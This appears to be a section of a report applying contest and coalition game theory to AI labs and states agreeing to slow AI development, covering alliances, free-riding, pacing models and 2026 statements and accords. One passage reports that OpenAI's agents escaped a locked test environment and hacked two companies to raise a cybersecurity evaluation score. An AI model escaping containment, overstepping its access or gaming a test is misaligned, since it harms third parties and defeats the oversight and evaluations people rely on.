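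Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single round between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. The possibility of a preemptive strike makes this worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, much as d restores the core among three labs. (Models in which the players race or pause over many rounds bear mainly on agreements to slow down.)

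### Alliances against rivals

The report has so far assumed that a group that leaves takes the prize without having to compete for it. Economists who study contests instead let the players decide how hard to compete. In the standard model, an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and the members of a winning alliance split the prize. An alliance combines its members' efforts, but each member has less to win and would rather leave the work to the others.

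*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) adds a second kind of cooperation, in which contestants share technology. In a partnership of t members, each bears the cost of only 1/t of its actual effort. Dollinger finds that no alliance is stable if the contestants cannot share technology. If they can, stability depends on how costs rise with effort and on what happens to a member that leaves.

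Take six labs that compete for a prize of 120. If all six ally, nobody needs to spend anything and each gets 20. Dollinger's model gives these payoffs to a single lab that leaves:

| What the other five do | Cost proportional to effort | Cost rises with the square of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stay allied and keep sharing technology with it | 83.3 | 45 |
| Stay allied and stop sharing technology with it | 30 | 11.7 |
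| Dissolve the alliance but keep sharing technology | 3.3 | 11.7 |

In the first row, a lab gains a lot by leaving. With proportional costs, the five remaining allies would each get only a fifth of the prize if they win, so together they put in a fifth as much effort as the lone lab, which wins five times out of six. If they deny it their technology, their effort costs them little enough to offset their small stakes, and the contest is even. The lone lab then wins 60 on average and spends 30, which is still better than staying.

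The threat of exclusion works when the cost of effort rises with its square. A small effort then costs very little, so each of the five allies makes one, and their efforts add up. The lone lab wins only one time in six. Dollinger proves that in this case a technology partnership of all the contestants, together with the threat of exclusion, keeps the grand alliance stable however many there are.

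Squared costs probably fit AI development better, because a lab that wants to double its pace has to bid for scarce chips and researchers. But the threat works only if a lab that leaves loses the technology. A lab whose researchers still know the training methods after it leaves is closer to the first row, where it gets 45 instead of 20. Leakage and rivalry therefore make each other worse. The last row shows another reason to stay, the fear that one departure will break up the whole alliance. That fear keeps the alliance together only if the other five would split up, and they may have good reasons not to.

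In laboratory contests, Ke, Konrad and Morath (*Brothers in Arms*) found much less free-riding within alliances than theory predicts, even among allies who never met, communicated or played together again. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) let players choose whether to ally and found that those committed to above-average effort preferred to stand alone. When the experimenters forced them into an alliance, they tried even harder and their partners reduced their effort. Company boards answer for far larger sums than volunteers in an experiment do, so this cooperation may not carry over to them. But the lab an alliance would most like to have, the one that plans to outspend everyone, would probably still prefer to stand alone.

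### Does the winner take all?

These results depend on how much the leader gains and how much everyone else loses. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, take the extreme case, in which one team gets the whole prize and every team pays for its own research. A team that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability

a × x / (b + x + y),

where a is the best chance its technology allows and b measures the difficulty of the research. Each team maximizes its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect a loss.

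Suppose the prize is worth 100 and b is 10 for both teams, while a is 0.6 for team 1 and 0.5 for team 2. Team 1 can spend up to 50 before it expects a loss, and team 2 can spend up to 40. Team 1 spends 50, and team 2 stays out because it would lose money at any level of spending. In general, only the team with the highest limit takes part, unless several teams are tied for the highest.

The result changes if the stronger team, team 1, wants profit. Without a rival it would spend only 14.5, which is low enough for team 2 to enter. In the resulting equilibrium, team 2 spends 31.7 and team 1 only 8.3, so the weaker team is more likely to win. A second prize makes teams spend more. Naudé and Dimitri welcome this because they expect it to improve research, but it also makes AGI more likely, so they want stronger public control.

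Under this model, the AI race of 2026 doesn't look winner-take-all. Neither Anthropic nor Google would spend billions on SpaceX's chips if only the strongest team could afford to enter, unless the leaders were almost exactly tied. xAI's case fits the model better, since its parent company, SpaceX, rents chips to the labs xAI was trying to beat. But even that is hard to explain if only rank matters. With just two rivals, no lease could benefit both, because whatever helped one would hurt the other. With more labs in the race, a lease could still benefit both sides at a third lab's expense, though SpaceX seems simply to prefer the money.

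Followers also catch up, partly through distillation. Anyone can download and run many of the Chinese models that trail the US frontier by about seven months. Abraham and colleagues say this kind of second-mover advantage would change their results. They also note that China may be focusing on using AI widely, which benefits a country even if it never comes first.

The best argument on the other side is that AI can speed up AI research, so a lab with better AI improves it faster and its lead grows. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up. The essay itself assumes that the first superintelligent AI could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building another.

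How far behind a steady seven-month lag leaves a follower depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability seven months after the leader. If the leader's capability doubles every seven months, the follower always has half of it. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lag leaves the follower with 1/128. Several labs could therefore stay close together for years and still be heading for a race that one of them wins outright. But the leader would have to keep its methods from leaking when they were most valuable, and the record on distillation gives little reason to expect that.

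A race can also be dangerous when the winner doesn't take everything. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), varies how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In most of the cases it examines, a race in which a small lead matters more is at least as dangerous as one in which it matters less, because cutting corners on safety gives a bigger advantage. When a tiny lead decides the race, rivals who know each other's capabilities take more risks than rivals who don't. When a small lead matters less, this knowledge often makes them safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

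Current evidence suggests that companies put a weight well below 1 on relative payoffs, since they earn money in second place and do business with their rivals. But the three-lab pool needs a weight of at most one sixth, and the weight can exceed that even in a market far from winner-take-all. States that see AI as military power probably put more weight on rank than companies do.

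## When outsiders benefit from an agreement they have not joined

If three labs agree to delay a dangerous training run, a fourth lab becomes safer too, even though it delays nothing. Economists call a coalition's effect on outsiders an externality. Here the outsider benefits, so every lab has a reason to stay out and let the others sign.

Suppose there are ten equal labs, and each one that holds back loses 25 but gives every lab, including itself, a gain of 10. A lab that holds back alone loses 25 and gains only 10, so no lab does. If all ten hold back, each loses 25 and gains 100, for a net gain of 75 per lab and 750 in total. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development in similar terms: each actor either restrains itself or advances, and each one that advances adds to everyone's risk.

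### A worth that depends on everyone else

A lab outside the pact gets 90 if the other nine hold back and nothing if none of them do, so no single number v(S) describes what it gets on its own. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the partition function, v(S, P), in 1963 to handle this problem. P is a partition of all the players into separate groups, and v(S, P) is what group S gets under that partition.

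We can work out this function for the ten labs by assuming that each group does what is best for its own members. When one member holds back, its group loses 25 but gains 30 if it has three members and only 20 if it has two, so a group holds back only if it has at least three members. A lab on its own therefore gets 90 if the other nine stay together, 70 if they split into seven and two, and 0 if they split into four pairs and a single lab.

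A lab that is thinking of leaving has to guess which partition will follow. Game theorists have defined several versions of the core that differ in this guess:

- In the alpha core, leavers count only on what they can get whatever the others do.
- In the gamma core, they expect the others to split into single players, each acting for itself.
- In the delta core, they expect the others to stay together and act as one group.

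*Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) credits the last two to Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*. For the ten labs, they give opposite answers. Under the gamma assumption, a single lab that leaves gets 0 and a larger group gets at most 65 per member, so an equal split of 75 each is stable. Under the delta assumption, any lab can get 90 by leaving. The ten would need 900 to be satisfied and have only 750, so the delta core is empty. (The alpha core gives the same answer as the gamma core here, because the worst the others can do to a leaver is to stop holding back. The two would differ if the others could also sabotage the leaver at their own expense.)

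Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, objects that all such assumptions about the others' reaction are ad hoc. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, instead assume that firms leaving a cartel don't know how the others will regroup and treat every possibility as equally likely. They find that a cartel of all the firms in a market is then stable only if there are two firms or at least eleven. In the ten-lab example, if one lab leaves, the other nine can regroup in 21,147 ways. A lab considering leaving alone expects about 42 if it treats them all as equally likely, so it stays.

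### Why the stable pact has three members

Most economists who study environmental treaties use a simpler test. A pact is internally stable if no member gains by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A pact that meets both conditions is self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the test to a 1983 study of cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. The test assumes that after a member leaves, the others stay together and choose again what is best for them.

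| Members of the pact | Each member gets | A member that leaves would get | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 225 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 300 |
| 6 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 450 |
| 9 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 675 |
| 10 | 75 | 90 | – | 750 |

A member of a pact of four gets 15, but would get 30 by leaving because the other three would keep holding back. In a pact of three, a member that leaves gets nothing, because the remaining two stop holding back. No outsider wants to join the three, since its payoff would fall from 30 to 15. So the only self-enforcing pact in which anyone holds back has three members, and it produces a total payoff of 225 out of a possible 750.

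The size of this pact is the cost of holding back divided by the benefit to each lab, 25/10, rounded up. The number of labs doesn't affect it, so with a hundred labs the pact would still have three members and would produce only 3% of what full cooperation would. A higher cost makes the pact larger but leaves less to gain. If holding back cost 85, nine labs would join, but even a pact of all ten would leave each with only 15.

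The treaty models give similar results. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties nobody can enforce from outside do little good when many countries share the resource. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2002) proved that, in a widely used version of the model, a stable treaty has two, three or four signatories when there are at least five countries.

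The usual test considers only one pact at a time, so it misses the further pacts that outsiders can form in the ten-lab example. Once three labs have formed a pact, three of the seven outsiders can form another and raise their own payoffs from 30 to 35. Three more can then do the same and go from 60 to 65. Nine labs now hold back in three separate pacts, and none of them wants to leave, because its two partners would stop holding back and its payoff would fall to 60.

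But this works only because each party must either hold back fully or not at all. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus considers ten identical countries that can each choose how much to cut emissions. They form five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. An agreement to slow down AI development is closer to Nordhaus's case, because each developer can choose how much to slow down. A ban on training runs above a certain size is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

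### Whether the others would dissolve the pact

All ten labs would stay if one departure dissolved the whole pact, since each lab would get 75 by staying and 0 by leaving. Chander and Tulkens (1997) used this assumption, called the gamma assumption, in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* to prove that a worldwide pollution treaty with payments between countries has a non-empty core. They therefore disagree with Barrett mostly about what the other members do after someone leaves.

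In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (2006), Chander and Tulkens defend the threat to dissolve an agreement if a country leaves it. A country facing this threat stays because it sees that it would end up with less by leaving, whereas remaining members who keep cooperating after a departure accept the loss it causes. Barrett did not consider this threat credible, and Nordhaus points out that such punishments also hurt the countries that carry them out.

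For ten equal labs, the sceptics have the better argument. If one lab leaves and the other nine carry on, each of the nine loses 10. If they dissolve the pact, each loses another 65. Chander and Tulkens accept that tolerating a minor player's departure may be rational, and one lab in ten is fairly minor. But in a pact of three, the remaining two do better by dissolving the pact. A pact between the United States and China could be similar if neither side thought it worthwhile to hold back alone.

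The threat of collapse can keep a lab in the pact even if collapse isn't certain. A lab that leaves the pact of ten gets 90 if the others keep the pact and 0 if they dissolve it, so it stays if it thinks the chance of collapse is above one in six. Labs might well think the chance is that high, since the remaining members could disagree about who should bear the cost.

The remaining members also have to notice a departure in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that the time left to respond to a secret breakout shrinks as computing power grows. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9.

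### Looking several departures ahead

A member that leaves may expect some of the others to follow, but not all. Farsighted players work out where the departures would stop.

Among the ten labs, departures from a pact of four or five would stop once three members remained. Members of these pacts get 15 or 25, but an outsider to a pact of three gets 30. A member of a pact of six already gets 35, so it stays. Pacts of seven and eight shrink to six, because an outsider to a pact of six gets 60, more than a member of either larger pact. A member of a pact of nine gets 65, so it stays. A pact of ten loses one member, which gets 90 because the other nine stay together. Farsighted labs can therefore sustain a pact of three, six or nine, and the pact of nine produces 675 of the possible 750.

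*International environmental agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2015) extends this reasoning to groups of countries that join or leave together. An earlier version of the paper found that farsighted agreements can be much larger than those in some previous models but are not always efficient. Bloch's own model, in which players take turns committing to groups they can't later change, gives much the same result for the ten labs. The first lab stays out, and the other nine then hold back.

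Still, the pact of nine holds only because each member expects two more to leave if it does. It would then get 60, which is 5 less than it gets by staying. If it expects the other eight to stay, it leaves, because it would then get 80. Labs that misjudge each other's costs even slightly could easily mispredict whether the others would stay.

### Penalties for staying out

A lab that stays out saves the cost of 25 and loses the benefit of 10 from its own restraint, so it gains 15. A penalty of more than 15 on outsiders outweighs this gain, and all ten labs then join.

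Nordhaus tested the idea for climate policy in a model with 15 regions. Members of a "climate club" agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. No region joins without a tariff, but with a 3% tariff the club achieves all the potential gains from cooperation at target prices of $12.50 and $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $100 per ton, some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions costs them more than the penalty.

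Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. The tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, which makes the threat to use them credible. A penalty that benefits those who impose it would be much harder to find for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes international export controls on advanced chips, under which violators could be fined and cut off by suppliers of chip-design software and firmware updates. But a supplier that cuts off a customer loses the sale, as SpaceX would if it stopped renting chips to Anthropic. Governments would probably have to order the cut-off or compensate the supplier, and they would still have little leverage over a country that makes its own chips.

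Penalties also become stronger as the pact grows. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 2 on every outsider. Three members together impose only 6, which is too little to make anyone join. Once the pact has eight members, an outsider faces a penalty of 16 and wants to join. The pact can therefore remain stuck at three members even though all ten would stay if they had started together.

The 15 is probably too low for a race. A lab that keeps going while nine rivals hold back may gain a commanding lead, so the last lab to sign could lose much more than 25 by holding back. For states, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on non-proliferation and enforcement against open violations, and draws parallels with past interventions over arms control. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*,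 warns that even powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. This concern is stronger for AI, since members could use control over chips to keep out competitors that pose no particular danger.

A charge for leaving is easier to agree on because it falls only on labs that have signed, but it gives outsiders no reason to sign. Grabisch and colleagues find that such a charge can make the stable pact larger, and a charge above 15 would keep a pact of all ten labs together.

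### Paying labs to join

Members can also pay outsiders to join. If the three labs in the self-enforcing pact can commit never to leave, they can bring in the other seven by paying each one 90, which is what it would get by staying out while everyone else held back. These payments take 630 of the 750 and leave each founder with 40, up from 5.

The commitment is difficult because each founder would get 90 by leaving, and no division of 750 can give all ten labs that much. Carraro and Siniscalco found the same for countries. Payments can increase the number of signatories, and even bring in every country, but only if some members commit themselves.

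Nordhaus leaves payments out of the climate club because members could fight over them. If any two of three regions can change how all three share the gain, some pair can always take more by leaving less for the third, as in the three-lab example with an empty core.

AI labs can compensate each other in many ways, including with money, chips and technology. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes deals in which labs share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance without a third party. Violations are easier to see because there are few labs, though setting up and verifying each deal still takes resources. Paying in instalments seems safer than sharing technology, because a lab can stop paying if the other breaks the deal but can't take back a training method.

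### Minimum participation and unequal labs

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. Suppose the labs' pact starts only if all ten sign. Each lab then gets 75 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, so it signs. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would each gain 65 by dropping the condition and going ahead. A lab that expects this will refuse and wait to collect 90 as an outsider. The condition is therefore only as credible as the threat to dissolve the pact. It also has to stay in force after the pact starts, so that the pact lapses if a member leaves.

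Such a clause must specify which labs count. *The Tragedy of Productivity* includes universities, open-source communities and deployers among the actors in AI development, and their number is growing. If everyone had to sign, any of them could block the pact. A threshold based on the signatories' share of advanced chips would be more practical, since a small lab couldn't block the pact and a new one wouldn't change the shares much. The draft superintelligence treaty instead proceeds in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures that need less political support than a full agreement.

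The labs considered so far have all been equal. In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, Singer and Musacchio (2010) considered 12 spacefaring nations of very different sizes that could agree to remove old satellites from orbit. When members could pay each other, 1,280 of the 4,096 possible coalitions were stable. The best stable coalition combined the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest, and it removed 46% as many satellites as full cooperation would.

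Inequality between labs can help even without payments. Suppose each of two leading labs provides a benefit of 20 to every lab by showing restraint, and each of the other eight provides 7.5, so that full cooperation is still worth 750. The two leaders can then form a self-enforcing pact alone. Each gets 40 at a cost of 25, and if either leaves, the other stops. The eight outsiders also get 40 each, and the total net benefit is 350 instead of 225.

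But not every kind of inequality is useful. Grabisch and colleagues describe earlier work in which large treaties were stable only if they included countries that suffered little from pollution and gained a lot from emitting, and these countries contributed little to the common good. For AI, the labs closest to dangerous capabilities matter most. If there are only two or three of them, a pact between them could achieve a good deal without anyone else, but it would lose much of its value as other labs caught up.

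## Agreements between AI developers to slow down

The simplest agreement to slow down is a pact between the two leading labs. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Unlike the labs in the ten-lab example, which each chose once whether to hold back, these firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

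### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

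Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain if they progress by the same amount. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only because it fears a disaster or its rival's response.

A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead:

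- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then waits for safety or its rival to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that it prefers to race forever.
- Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race on.

Suppose full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, a rival at full speed lowers them by 10% a year, safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. These rates come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with its unit of time taken to be a decade. Assume also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two equally advanced firms race from the threshold, their profits grow by 10% a year and they face an annual risk λ, so racing is worth 1/(0.30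 − 0.10 + λ) years of current profits to each firm. If they pace at half speed, their profits grow by only 5% a year but they face no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profits to each.

| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
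| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | racing only | none |
| 6% | 3.85 | 4.00 | racing or pacing | about 10 months |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | racing or pacing | about 6 years |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | pacing only | any |

Pacing becomes possible once the risk reaches 5%, or (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing. Below that, a firm has no reason to pace, because racing forever gets it at least the racing value whatever its rival does. Racing stops being stable above 10%, or (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up if it slows down alone. Above that level, a leader would accept the loss for a while just to avoid the risk.

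When the risk is between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose the risk is 9% and the leader is on the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows down to the pace of safety, its rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of the leader's current profits if the rival then slows down too, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45. The leader's choice therefore depends on whether it expects its rival to slow down after catching up.

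In this middle range, each firm can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the pact. The threat is credible because once one firm races, the danger exists anyway, and the other does best by racing too. By contrast, the threat to dissolve a pact of ten labs was hard to believe because the remaining nine would lose by carrying it out.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because racing then brings less extra growth. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost at full speed. At a constant risk of 9%, two equally advanced firms above the threshold will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 15 months. If an agreement comes later than that, they would face too much danger and give up too much growth while waiting.

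### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs have models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

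The last column of the table applies their formula. At a risk of 9%, the pact would survive even a lag of several years. At 6% it would survive a lag of up to about ten months, and at 5.5% up to five months. So secrecy does the most damage when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms that underestimate the risk could easily think it is that low.

### A third firm

The danger in this model depends only on the most capable firm, which changes the free-rider problem. In the ten-lab case, a lab outside the pact benefited from the others' restraint, and the self-enforcing pact had only three members. Here, a lab that races past the threshold makes everyone unsafe, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on the others' restraint.

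But two labs that pace also get no safety if a third one races. Suppose there are three equally advanced labs, and each rival's progress costs a lab half as much as before. At a risk of 9%, two labs that keep pacing while the third races each get 2.74 years of current profits, but they would each get 3.45 if all three raced, so they will race too. A pact therefore has to include every lab that could pass the threshold while the pact lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer arrived.

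A two-firm model also can't include a group that defects together. Suppose two of the three labs leave the pact and pool their chips and methods, which lets both go faster than either could alone. The third lab notices at once and races. With the same figures, each lab in the pair still gains by leaving if pooling makes it more than about 27% faster, as long as the extra speed adds no risk. A pair could therefore form a blocking coalition even though no single lab would break the pact.

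### Would states choose a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop superintelligence. Each either races or pauses to make its system safe. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

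Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. In one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give these results:

- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

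If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. So a state has to either trust its rival or think that losing control would be many times worse than winning is good.

The limits are different for unequal states. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. But the state behind can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it does so until C reaches about 3.6. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm behind also races while the leader waits, but this is harmless because it only catches up. In this model, the state behind may overtake the leader with an unsafe system. That seems closer to the fear in Washington. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Treasury's position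 in September was that the United States can't pause because China won't.

In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, one of the two states still wins when both pause. Their result, like RAND's, is therefore about a slower and safer race rather than a ban, though they call the pause a moratorium. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more players. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is mostly open letters, polls and new safety institutes, which are weak signs of what a state would give up.

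Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of tamper-resistant AI chips, ask how much the first state to break an agreement would gain. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers. Winning the race is worth U, the race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the state that defects first wins with probability w. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

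U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

If the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. If U is 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

The value of w depends on the kind of agreement. If the chips only report their activity, each side can detect a violation quickly and respond with its own chips, so w stays near one half and defecting is worth about 0.68. If the chips instead block forbidden work, the agreement is harder to break, but a state that gets around the controls faces a rival whose chips are still locked. If that raises w to 0.8, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. The first defector therefore gains less from an agreement that only verifies compliance. But such an agreement leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a very fast race can begin immediately if it collapses. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that defection would look more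 tempting if the model treated defeat by a rival as better than catastrophe, as most states probably would.

Their model has two players, but their discussion of how to govern the chips shows what adding a third could do. Suppose the rules on the chips expire unless a majority of three powers renews them. Any two can then refuse to renew the rules and make demands of the third. Pairs have the same power in the three-lab example, where it leaves the core empty.

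### From the July statement to the September essay

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor reports that OpenAI stopped training only the model involved. Either way, OpenAI slowed down without an agreement, much as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model would if it suddenly thought the risk was very high.

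The incident also shows a weakness in the version with a lag, which assumes that an AI model creates risk only once a firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. If secret AI models are dangerous from the start, a firm that cheats faces the risk before it earns anything, so cheating is less attractive than that version implies.

A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number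 of signatories later rose to 1,386. They didn't promise to slow anything down, so there was no commitment for anyone to break or for a rival to check.

Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. In the *Wall Street Journal*, he objected to leaving control of superintelligence to a few institutions. Meta's refusal is enough to make a pact among the others pointless if Meta can pass the safety threshold, but if it is too far behind, the others can slow down without it for a while.

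On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: the July incident, and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors since about the summer. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for safety research. His plan has three steps:

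1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. (Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.)

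Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk gave their support that same day. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

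None of these replies included a speed or a date. They may still have some value in the middle range of risk, where each firm wants to slow down if it expects the others to. But a firm that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so it would have good reason to give the same reply.

OpenAI did delay the launch of its Astra model that month, to strengthen safeguards and ensure it met a cybersecurity threshold. This was a concrete action, and it probably cost OpenAI some revenue. But delaying a launch doesn't necessarily slow development. If OpenAI kept improving its models in the meantime, the delay only widened the gap between the models it had and the ones its rivals could see, which makes a pact harder to sustain.

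Outside evaluators can reduce that gap. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using them for this purpose and, like Amodei, give METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as an example. Anthropic acted on its promise in the autumn, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators can show rivals whether Anthropic is racing, if the rivals get to see the findings, but a pact also requires Anthropic to know whether its rivals are racing, which its own evaluators can't show. Amodei therefore wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators too.

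Labs that agree to slow down could check compliance by testing each other's models. A rival would have a strong reason to look hard for violations, but it would also see the outputs of unreleased models, and it could use those outputs alone to train a model that imitates the original (distillation). Labs would therefore be more willing to give access to a neutral evaluator.

### The White House accord

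On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

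*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. A company that breaks it therefore faces no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown two months earlier. He could sign because the accord doesn't require one. A company that intends to race gives up very little by signing, so the list of signatories is almost no evidence of which companies would slow down.

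The audits could matter more, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pact lasts only if rivals find out soon enough that someone is racing. An auditor helps with this if it publishes its findings or gives them to a regulator that can act on them, but not if it reports only to the company's own board. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it did, American companies would have something to lose by breaking it, but it still wouldn't cover Chinese developers.

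### Limits on speed and on capability

In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

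Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected the next day that this relies too much on a slowdown within the United States. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal.

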